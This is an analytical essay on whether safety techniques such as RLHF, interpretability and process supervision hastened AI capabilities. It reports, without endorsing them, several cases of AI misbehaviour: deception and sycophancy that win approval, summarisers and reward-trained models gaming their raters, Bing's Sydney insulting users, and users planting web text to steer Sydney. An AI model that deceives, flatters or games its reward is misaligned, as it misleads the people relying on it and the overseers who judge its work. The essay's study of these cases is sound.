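Ren and colleagues draw a much bolder conclusion from their statistics, that measurement should replace alignment theory. They describe alignment theory as reasoning from large, abstract risks down to particular research problems, and call it "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research". They accept that speculation can help identify dangers in advance.

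The best evidence that arguments alone can't show how closely safety work is tied to capabilities comes from robustness benchmarks. People have defended work on all kinds of deliberate attack with much the same arguments, for instance that intelligence alone doesn't stop a system from being fooled. Yet scores on an older test of misleading sentences have an 81.5 per cent correlation with capabilities, while resistance to jailbreaks has a negative correlation.

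But this evidence is about benchmarks, and a bad benchmark doesn't refute the theory behind a field. Alignment theorists worry that a capable system might pursue the wrong goal or deceive its supervisors, while MT-Bench measures how well a model answers questions. Its high correlation with general capabilities shows that MT-Bench is a poor test of alignment, which is consistent with the theorists' concerns. Ren and colleagues write that, if the dangerous cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

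The paper also did not test how well theorists predict correlations, which would have required asking them for forecasts before looking at the data. Instead, Hendrycks, one of the paper's authors, wrote the lists of arguments for and against each field himself, under headings that call them "dubious". Some abstract reasoning has been fairly accurate. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that deceiving people might be a more efficient way for an AI system to win approval than earning it. Sycophancy is a mild form of such deception, and among 2024 models it was worse in the more capable ones.

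The deepest problem is that no one can tell from a correlation which safety properties matter. A test of whether a model avoids the letter "e" might have no correlation with capabilities, but it would not be a safety test. Choosing a useful safety test requires an argument about what could go wrong, which alignment theorists try to supply. The narrower advice of Ren and colleagues still holds: researchers who claim to have improved safety separately from capabilities should measure both.

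### The safety-capabilities ratio

Hendrycks and Mazeika had already proposed a way for researchers to do this with their own methods. A researcher measures how much a method improves performance on a safety goal and how it affects a stand-in for general capabilities, such as accuracy at recognising images. Their example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Image models with higher accuracy are usually better at detecting anomalies. A method improves the balance between safety and capabilities if it makes a model better at this than its accuracy would predict.

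Nobody can calculate the safety-capabilities ratio, because safety and capabilities have no common unit. A ratio would also leave out the size of the effects. Suppose one project adds 10 units of safety and 2 of capability, while another adds 1 unit of safety and 0.1 of capability. The second has the better ratio, 10 against 5, but the first adds ten times as much safety and twenty times as much capability. Choosing between them requires a view on how harmful a unit of capability is. So the ratio can help someone compare projects of similar size, but not decide whether to do either.

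Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply the capabilities. Others believe a company with good motives should race ahead of its rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt anyone could reliably keep such a lead, and they think the resources might reduce risk more if they went to safety research. They have more sympathy for the worry that safety work may create false confidence and lead companies to release models sooner. In 2022 they thought this was mostly a danger for the future, because many companies had no credible safety effort.

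### What researchers report about their own work

To make such checks routine, Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire called an X-Risk Sheet. Six of its 15 questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers explain how their work improves safety more than capabilities, and then name a way in which it could hasten general capabilities or the onset of extreme risks. They also tick a box if the work:

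- advances tasks that usually belong to capabilities research;
- helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency;
- concerns a skill that goes with general cognitive ability in people;
- improves safety as a by-product of improving capabilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for several published papers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* is about training image models on pictures altered to fool them. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* introduces text adventure games that measure whether AI agents behave morally. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* trains anomaly detectors on varied examples of unusual data.

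| Paper | Possible boost to capabilities | Reason given for discounting it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Other work on the same kind of training improved language models | A one-off gain, and not part of this paper |
| Jiminy Cricket | Changes to a software library made GPT-2 generate text more efficiently | A minor part of the work, and other tools gave similar speed-ups |
| Outlier Exposure | Better anomaly detection could help models choose what to learn from | Little crossover between the two fields so far |

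All three sheets describe a plausible route to greater capabilities, but the box for general goals is unticked on each. For Jiminy Cricket, this is hard to reconcile with the wording, because efficiency is one of the listed goals and the team did improve it. Hendrycks and Mazeika left the box empty because others had already made similar improvements. Their reasoning may be right, but it concerns whether the work was replaceable, and the box covers only whether the work helps capabilities.

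The sheet on adversarial attacks has the strongest case that its method does not advance capabilities, since the method lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary images and makes training more expensive. These drawbacks are also why most companies that classify images were not using it. Companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that has no drawbacks for them, and even more likely to adopt one that improves their product.

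Sheets like these are more reliable as lists of possible side effects than as estimates of their size. None of the three gives a figure for how much anyone's capabilities research sped up. Hendrycks and Mazeika also co-wrote the papers on Jiminy Cricket and Outlier Exposure, so they were judging their own work. Ren and colleagues, who include both men, observe that presenting capabilities work as safety work can help researchers win grants, and that companies do it for their image. The sheets' questions on capabilities cover only the work itself, not the later careers of the people who learned from it.

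An outsider with before-and-after measurements would be a better judge. Even without measurements, an outsider may be more willing to point out an awkward side effect. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed one out in other people's work on training language models to satisfy users' preferences. They wrote that users prefer smarter models, so such training can amount to making models more intelligent in general.

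## The case of RLHF and ChatGPT

If any safety technique has shortened AI timelines noticeably, it is probably RLHF. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, whose success set off a race between the largest technology companies.

### How RLHF works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The model can then continue almost any document, but it is a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF makes the answers that people like more probable, in three steps:

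1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score.
3. The first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a modest number of human ratings can guide a great deal of training.

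In the second step, the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

**chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73 per cent. If they score the same, it is 50 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

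The third step can go wrong because the reward model only approximates human judgement. In one OpenAI experiment, a model that earned reward for positive sentiment learned to steer every text towards a wedding party. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its original behaviour. The quantity that they maximize, on average over many answers, is:

**score − β × ln(probability of the answer now / its original probability)**

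Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.2, and the wedding party scores 3 while a sensible answer scores 2. The original model gave the sensible answer half the time and the wedding party one time in a thousand. A model that always gave the sensible answer would get 2 − 0.2 × ln 2 = 1.86, and one that always described the wedding party would get 3 − 0.2 × ln 1,000 = 1.62. Without the penalty, the second model would score higher.

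### Why safety researchers wanted it

Nobody knows how to define good behaviour in a formula, but people can often recognise it. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) explains that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment train a model to act in ways that people rate highly. Christiano never expected the basic version to be enough, because the consequences of an action can be hard to judge and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to stop it.

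Christiano was more interested in the remedies, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, and iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to judge tasks they couldn't judge alone. Both require a model to learn from expensive human evaluations, and before 2017 most of the researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical. He worked on RLHF to show it could be done, so that people would start on the harder problems.

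### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He considered using artificial feedback for the first experiment, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. In the resulting paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, people compared pairs of short video clips. Software agents learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with feedback on less than one per cent of what they did. One simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons. A reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier flip.

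Applying RLHF to language was harder. An early prototype that Christiano built with Alec Radford in 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Irving, who joined that year, was more convinced that language models were the right place to study alignment, and in 2018 he started a larger team. In its first project, finished in 2019, the team trained versions of GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. The summarising models scored well with raters, largely by copying whole sentences from the articles. This was a mild case of the failure Christiano had predicted, in which a model learns what raters reward instead of what they want.

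A second paper on summaries followed in 2020, after Christiano had taken over the team. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on human comparisons to those of an ordinary fine-tuned model ten times its size. Christiano writes that the method then seemed ready for production, and some of the team began to apply it to OpenAI's products. This led to InstructGPT in early 2022. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022.

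RLHF also gave OpenAI a reason to build bigger models. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that his team wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with". GPT-1 was too limited for that, so he and other safety researchers joined Radford in training larger ones. Christiano thinks the strongest argument that the work did harm is about the role safety-minded people played in training language models, not about RLHF.

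### What ChatGPT set off

UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to a Reuters report quoted in a comment on Christiano's post. The UBS analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

Rivals had not reacted this strongly to GPT-3. According to Hao, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, had urged colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Google then declared a "code red" and merged its two main AI laboratories. Meta's leaders, who had turned down similar requests from their own researchers, also changed course. Chinese companies and investors began to fund very large models once ChatGPT had shown that customers would pay for them. Hao concludes that before ChatGPT, OpenAI was the only company willing to spend without limit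 on scaling.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about the risks of AI, calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He thinks newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

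Nielsen may be right that good behaviour was essential to ChatGPT's success, but RLHF may not have been essential, because other methods can also make a chatbot polite. Christiano and his critics disagree mainly about whether those methods would have worked well enough.

### Christiano's defence and his estimate

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and developers could fix obvious problems in cruder ways. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody else would develop it. More generally, he expected safety research to contribute only a small part of total progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed AI up.

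He also thought it unwise to delay AI by making it worse at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. And he argued that holding RLHF back would create an overhang.

One commenter objected that Christiano's work on RLHF had either achieved nothing, because others would have developed it anyway, or sped up capabilities. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner, and that the downsides have to be weighed against the benefits before anyone can call the work harmful overall. This reply also limits his defence, however, because any advance his work brought forward for safety was also available sooner for products.

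Long after publishing the post, he added a footnote with what he called wild guesses. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10. He guessed he had sped up progress by "a few tenths of a percent" over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

The figures are consistent. Four years is 1,461 days, and 0.3 per cent of that is 4.4 days. A range of 0.2 to 0.5 per cent gives 3 to 7 days. If each of the top 100 people added 0.3 per cent, their total would be 30 per cent, leaving 70 per cent for chips, money and everyone else.

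But the field's growth would since have shrunk that head start. If research effort tripled every year, the field of 2023 could have made up 4.4 days of 2020's work in about four hours. This would not hold if Christiano also brought the growth itself forward. If the rush of investment began a week earlier, everything that depended on it could also come up to a week earlier. He seems to have this possibility in mind when he writes that hastening "a ChatGPT-style wakeup by a week" did no major harm, since so little work on reducing AI risk took place in a typical week of 2018.

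### Ten billion dollars or a few weeks

Christiano's main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. This attribution is inferred from Christiano's footnote, which mentions "Oliver's comments below", and from other commenters, who credit the replies to "Paul". Habryka wrote that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

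Christiano at first found Habryka's estimate of ChatGPT's effect on AI investment totally unreasonable. Investment also depended on Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI, the success of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and the release of GPT-3, among many other things. If each had an effect that large, he thought, they would add up to far more than the total change in investment.

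This objection is weaker than it sounds, as Christiano partly conceded. The effects of independent causes partly cancel out, so to find the typical total effect, you add their squares and take the square root. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Another commenter pointed out that causes can also depend on one another. For example, if a company needed both of its founders, its whole effect depended on each of them.

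Habryka then explained his figure by estimating total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this investment varies by about half, depending on market conditions and products, and that products account for half of the variation. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 per cent of this, which seemed modest for the most successful AI product so far.

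Christiano had been thinking of a much smaller total. Once he saw that Habryka meant a rise of 2 to 5 per cent, he was probably happy to agree. He thought that such a rise might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

Most of the gap arises because Habryka expected much of ChatGPT's $10 billion to be aimed directly at AGI. He guessed that this made the money three to five times as harmful as other AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka attributed the rest to a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race between companies, and to the likelihood that the first investment would attract more.

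A third commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together. The commenter reasoned that if four large companies each invested $50 billion, each would be paying for about 55,000 people to work on AI, when their whole staffs numbered 100,000 to 200,000. An extra $10 billion would be 20 per cent of the commenter's total, and at Christiano's rate of exchange it would bring AGI forward by 8 to 10 weeks, which is within Habryka's range.

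However, Habryka's $10 billion figure depends on the total, because he justified it as 8 to 20 per cent of a quarter of all investment. If the total is $50 billion, a quarter is $12.5 billion, and the same reasoning credits ChatGPT with only $1 billion to $2.5 billion, which is again 2 to 5 per cent of the total. The size of the total, which took up much of the exchange, therefore doesn't change ChatGPT's percentage share unless there is separate evidence for the $10 billion.

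### Would supervised training have done as well?

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead used supervised learning, which trains a model to imitate examples of good conversations. He thought people were impressed because ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because few had noticed how good language models had become.

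Comparing two of OpenAI's models provides a partial test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, available by March 2022, with supervised learning on the answers that human reviewers had rated most highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences. One commenter who had worked with these models most days for a year found the improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 much larger than that from 002 to 003. Another had run small Turing tests on 002 with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out.

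Comparing ChatGPT with text-davinci-002 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, and ChatGPT could apparently remember more of a conversation, which is unrelated to RLHF. More importantly, text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings. People scored its answers, and it learned to produce more like the best ones, which some people would also call a form of RLHF. The comparison therefore tests whether a reward model and reinforcement learning add much to simpler uses of human feedback, but it can't show how well a chatbot would do without human feedback.

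InstructGPT provides a more controlled comparison, because OpenAI trained versions of the same model in different ways. Raters liked plain GPT-3 least, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt more, the supervised version more still, and the version with reinforcement learning most. This supports Habryka on the direction of the effect, but raters judged typical quality, which isn't the same as success with the public.

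### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, and it argued with users and insulted them. In a comment, *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, the writer Gwern Branwen suggested that Microsoft had taken a more advanced OpenAI model and hurriedly trained it on sample dialogues, without RLHF, perhaps because OpenAI didn't want to share years of user feedback. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was GPT-4, and Branwen considers the rest of his guess confirmed too.

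Habryka saw this as the experiment that he and Christiano had lacked. If Microsoft had used the next best method for several months and the result was "economically unviable", then RLHF had made ChatGPT commercially viable. GPT-4 was also a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT, so Sydney's problems weren't due to a lack of intelligence.

The first of at least three other explanations is carelessness. One commenter noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF in the narrow sense. That suggests Microsoft did supervised training badly. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* links to a complaint on Microsoft's own forum from 23 November 2022, in which a user in India quoted the bot as calling itself "perfect and superior". Microsoft therefore had more than two months' warning. A commenter on *Bing Chat is blatantly,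 aggressively misaligned* cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also told Microsoft the model needed more training.

The second explanation is web search. Sydney could read pages that users had written about it, and some users tried to steer it by planting text online, which ChatGPT's users could not do. The third, raised as a possibility in the original post about Bing Chat, is that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in its own chatbot a month later, after about six months of further training that included RLHF. It was far better behaved, so size alone can't explain Sydney's failures. Those six months also involved much more work than Microsoft seems to have done, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from RLHF rather than the extra effort.

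Sydney is most useful as evidence about a chatbot's worst behaviour. Branwen argues that average scores on ordinary questions are a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people try to provoke a company's product. Two methods that are almost equally good at writing a useful email can differ greatly in how well they avoid a scandal. One commenter accepted that the average difference was small, but guessed that RLHF helped more with avoiding bad answers and that companies decide what to release largely by how well a model avoids them.

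### Later evidence on training methods

A later experiment at Meta supports Christiano about typical answers and Habryka about the worst ones. In 2023, researchers built LIMA by fine-tuning a language model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In 65 per cent of comparisons with text-davinci-003, raters preferred LIMA's answer or thought the two equally good. The two systems started from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but it shows that imitation can produce a good assistant. The researchers also warned that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that hostile prompts could often lead it to give weak answers.

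Companies nevertheless adopted RLHF, and by mid-2023 it had become the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*. They would probably not have paid for so many ratings if imitation had worked as well. Reinforcement learning itself proved less essential. Direct preference optimization, introduced that year, trains a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the effect of this training by comparing one open model's answers before and after it. The earlier answer is already fluent and on topic, as one would expect if preference training mostly refines a model that can already do the task.

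Both men's estimates also left out the reasoning models that companies have trained since late 2024, using reinforcement learning with automatic checks of mathematics and code in place of human ratings. This training has improved capabilities far more directly than making a chatbot polite. The tools and experience companies gained from RLHF probably helped. But reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF, and PPO, a standard algorithm for it, came from OpenAI researchers working on games and robots, so safety research does not deserve credit for the whole development.

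Supervised training alone would probably have produced a chatbot good enough to amaze the public, though with more scandals and restrictions. Habryka's "at least half" therefore looks too high, but Christiano's "very similar" seems to understate RLHF's effect for companies that worry about their reputations.

### Method, product and release

Some of the disagreement disappears if we separate the effects of RLHF as a method, ChatGPT as a product, and the timing of OpenAI's release. Christiano's estimate of a few days is narrower than any of these, since it covers only one person's work over four years.

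| What one imagines away | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's effect | Small, since supervised training would have done about as well | At least half, so at least 4–8 weeks |
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | Perhaps a few days | No estimate |

The method alone did not start a race. OpenAI published the first paper in 2017 and the InstructGPT results in early 2022, and during 2022 it sold models that had learned from human ratings, without causing anything like the excitement that followed ChatGPT that winter. The effect that the narrower form of RLHF would have had without a chat interface is harder to judge, because text-davinci-003, which used it, came out only days before ChatGPT.

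Microsoft was already testing its own chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and DeepMind had published a paper in September 2022 on Sparrow, a dialogue agent that it trained with RLHF. Sparrow is an exception to Habryka's claim that, apart from Anthropic, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF. But the two chatbots are weak evidence that others would have developed the method independently. Habryka had asked for an example that did not trace back to Christiano's circle, and neither qualifies, since Irving was one of Sparrow's senior authors and Microsoft's model came from OpenAI. Christiano's best candidate was John Schulman. Christiano believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and that Schulman would have done this or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully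 that RLHF would speed up commercialization.

Of the three, ChatGPT's release is the easiest to put a date on. Christiano thought the public would have noticed the progress in language models by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before, even without ChatGPT. GPT-4 appeared on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If it would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT's release brought the race forward by at most 15 weeks, and powerful AI by no more than that. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks would require powerful AI to arrive sooner by nearly all of that time, even though chips and data centres take years to build. His estimate is more plausible if OpenAI would otherwise have sold GPT-4 only to developers, which might have delayed the public reaction much longer.

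By the same calculation, if ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year and GPT-4 would have caused the same rise 104 days later, ChatGPT's release added about $2.8 billion in total. Christiano had suggested describing the effect this way, as a sum of money moved forward by some length of time. Hao's evidence that Google and Meta held back for more than two years after GPT-3 is a reason to doubt that the delay would have been only 104 days, but it doesn't show that they would have ignored GPT-4.

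### From a famous case to an ordinary project

People discuss RLHF because it became part of a famous product. Using it to estimate the side effects of alignment research is like using Google's history to estimate the return on a typical start-up, because for every method like RLHF there are hundreds of papers that no product team ever used.

That makes the case more useful as a rough upper bound than as an average. Even on Habryka's figures, RLHF's share of the effect was about one to two months, and many people contributed to it. If fifty people shared that equally, each would account for about a day. The bound is not strict, because "at least half" could mean more than half and a future method might have a larger effect.

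Rare cases can still account for most of the average effect. If one safety project in 500 brought AI forward by 4 to 8 weeks and the rest had no effect, a project picked at random would bring it forward by between one and three hours in expectation. That is small, but many times the four minutes calculated earlier for an average safety researcher. A person who wants to limit their effect on timelines should therefore worry more about whether their project could be the one in 500 than about the effect of a typical project.

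By 2020 there were signs that RLHF might be unusual. It made models better at what customers wanted, it worked on the most general systems available, and colleagues were already moving it into products. The safety benefit also took longer than Christiano had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on much smaller models, and he says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He now considers this the best argument that his early start achieved little, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else meanwhile.

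Habryka says he had warned people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Some answered that, if so, researchers who cared mainly about capabilities would already be working on it. Few were, but companies later adopted RLHF almost everywhere. So a lack of interest from product teams is weak evidence that a safety method has no commercial value.

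## Other techniques that began in safety work

Several techniques less famous than RLHF also began in safety work. People mostly discuss them because somebody suspected a side effect, so they are not a random sample either. For each technique, it matters why researchers developed it, who used it to improve capabilities, how much it improved them, and whether someone would have developed it anyway.

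### Induction heads and cheaper architectures

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety as the reason for their work. They hoped that understanding a model's internal structure would let people address its safety problems more systematically and anticipate those of more powerful models.

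In-context learning is a language model's ability to predict the later words of a text better than the earlier ones by using what came before. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggested that part of this ability comes from induction heads, small mechanisms that continue repeated patterns. If a story has mentioned Marta Novak once, an induction head makes "Novak" more likely the next time "Marta" appears. It does the same with random symbols, so the model must have learned a general rule. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and found that, in those with more than one layer, induction heads formed just as in-context learning suddenly improved. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced the ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

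Within ten months, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) drew on this work to design a new architecture called H3. A transformer's attention layers compare each token (a word or part of a word) with the others, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text. They need much less computation for long texts, but they were worse than transformers at language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

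"Hungry Hungry Hippos" tested existing state space models on two toy tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues for the idea that such tasks account for most of a transformer's in-context learning. In the induction task, a model must recall which symbol followed a special marker. In associative recall, it sees several pairs of symbols and must later complete one of them. The existing models did badly, so the researchers built H3 to add two missing abilities, remembering the token after a particular event and comparing tokens across the text.

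| Type of layer | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between Gated State Spaces and attention. When Fu and colleagues added two attention layers to H3, the hybrid reached 19.6 and beat the pure transformer. However, Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so in the most successful design H3 lowered perplexity by only 0.2 points.

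Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* and removed attention entirely. They too used recall and induction tasks to help choose their design, and they describe these tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer with 20 per cent less training computation.

If that one-fifth saving in computation had held for the largest models, it would have made their training 1.25 times as efficient. When efficiency triples every year, that is worth about 74 days of software progress, or 37 days of AI progress if software is half of the total. But Poli and colleagues tested language models with fewer than a billion parameters, and no public evidence shows that a frontier company replaced attention with Hyena. The essay *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* predicted that the two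 papers would probably not shorten timelines much, because this type of architecture was unlikely to become the best available.

The line of research continued. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, credits H3 as the first to close most of the gap with attention. It also describes FlashConv, the fast code that Fu and colleagues wrote for H3, as a direct ancestor of later code that uses AI chips efficiently. FlashConv came from studying how chips move data in and out of memory and did not obviously draw on induction heads. Tri Dao, one of the H3 team, later co-wrote Mamba, a better-known state space model whose paper again used an induction task as a test. By 2025 NVIDIA had combined Mamba layers with a few attention layers in its Nemotron-H models. Leading companies with closed models do not publish their architectures, so a larger effect is possible,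 but nobody has shown one.

Much of this would probably have happened without Anthropic's paper. *Zoology* (2023) traces work on associative recall back to 1969, and notes that other architecture designers had already used toy tasks to check their ideas. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to think these particular tasks mattered for language. The Hyena team wrote that their work would not have been possible without, among other things, research on how transformers work inside, but acknowledgements tend to be generous. Designers who wanted to know why state space models lagged behind attention also had good reason to compare the two on simple memory tasks. The safety work may have saved them some months.

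### Whether to publish interpretability research

Some readers took H3 as proof that the worry about interpretability was no longer theoretical. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concludes that most good interpretability research should not be published, and that there are less risky ways to share it. One example can't support so broad a rule. Supporting it would also require some idea of how many interpretability papers didn't advance capabilities, and of what safety researchers would have missed if the work had stayed private.

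Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of alignment, takes a narrower position in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supports interpretability research and thinks keeping it private is much less important than keeping direct capabilities research private. But he expects that if the field learns enough to make a real difference to safety, it will stumble on serious capability improvements first. He thinks that before this happens, researchers should start sharing their findings only within a network of people committed to not using them to advance capabilities. He guessed that the field was not yet close to that point and that secrecy would hinder its growth.

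One reader objected that interpretability produces software as well as insights, and that software improves when thousands of people use it, report problems and fix them. This reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, in five years, everyone could easily look inside their models and did so. That trade is attractive only if looking inside would reveal the dangerous failures and developers would then act on them. But secrecy does have a real drawback, because a small group would find fewer of a tool's faults.

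People on both sides accept that interpretability had done little for capabilities by 2023, and many add that it had done little for alignment either. If its usefulness for the two grows together, the harmlessness of early work doesn't show that later work will be harmless. Someone who understood exactly how a network solved a problem could check its reasoning, but could also build a better network. Another reader of Soares's essay suggested that demand for such insights might rise because most progress had come from trying out changes to see which ones helped, and this becomes more expensive as models grow.

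Secrecy also protects less than it seems to when research happens inside a frontier AI company. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, two of Anthropic's founders, co-wrote "In-context Learning and Induction Heads". Keeping the paper private would have delayed a group of Stanford academics, but not Anthropic, the company best placed to use it.

A workable compromise is to publish by default, except when the researcher can already name a capability that the finding would improve. Those findings can go to a few trusted colleagues first. This rule would miss surprises, possibly including H3, but a rule that tries to prevent every surprise would shut down the field. Publishing by default also spares beginners some worry, since a first project rarely contains an insight that anyone at a frontier company needs.

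### Process supervision

A model rewarded only for correct final answers can reach them by bad reasoning. Process supervision instead rewards each correct step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They wanted fewer logical mistakes, a goal for any maths tutor or coding assistant, but they also argued that the method was safer. It trains a model to follow reasoning that people have approved, whereas a model rewarded for outcomes may learn any trick that produces them. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment work, was a co-author, so the work had both a capability and a safety motive.

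People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to maths problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the chance that each step was correct, and these chances were multiplied to score the whole solution. Five steps at 95 per cent each give a score of 0.77. If one of the five drops to 20 per cent, the score falls to 0.16, even if the final answer looks plausible.

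To test the reward model, the team had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and submitted the one with the highest score. This solved 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. A reward model trained on final answers alone reached 72.4 per cent, and taking the most common answer reached 69.6 per cent. The two reward models were trained on different data, so the team also ran smaller experiments without this difference, and process supervision again did better.

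Safety methods often reduce a model's performance, which researchers call an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision had a negative alignment tax because it improved both safety and performance, and they hoped this would encourage companies to adopt it. However, they measured only performance. They argued that process supervision was safer but did not test whether the resulting models were more honest or easier to control. They also warned that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond maths.

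*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it trained a reasoning model, suggests that process supervision did not lead to the reasoning models that followed it. The paper's main experiment rewarded a model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The model's score on a difficult American school maths competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent without any labels for individual steps. If process supervision had led to these reasoning models, it would rival RLHF as an example of spillover.

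DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. Outside simple cases, it is hard to define a single step. It is also hard to judge whether a step is right, because models do this unreliably and people are too slow to do it on a large scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing power. DeepSeek still found such models good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs, but the benefit did not carry over to large-scale reinforcement learning.

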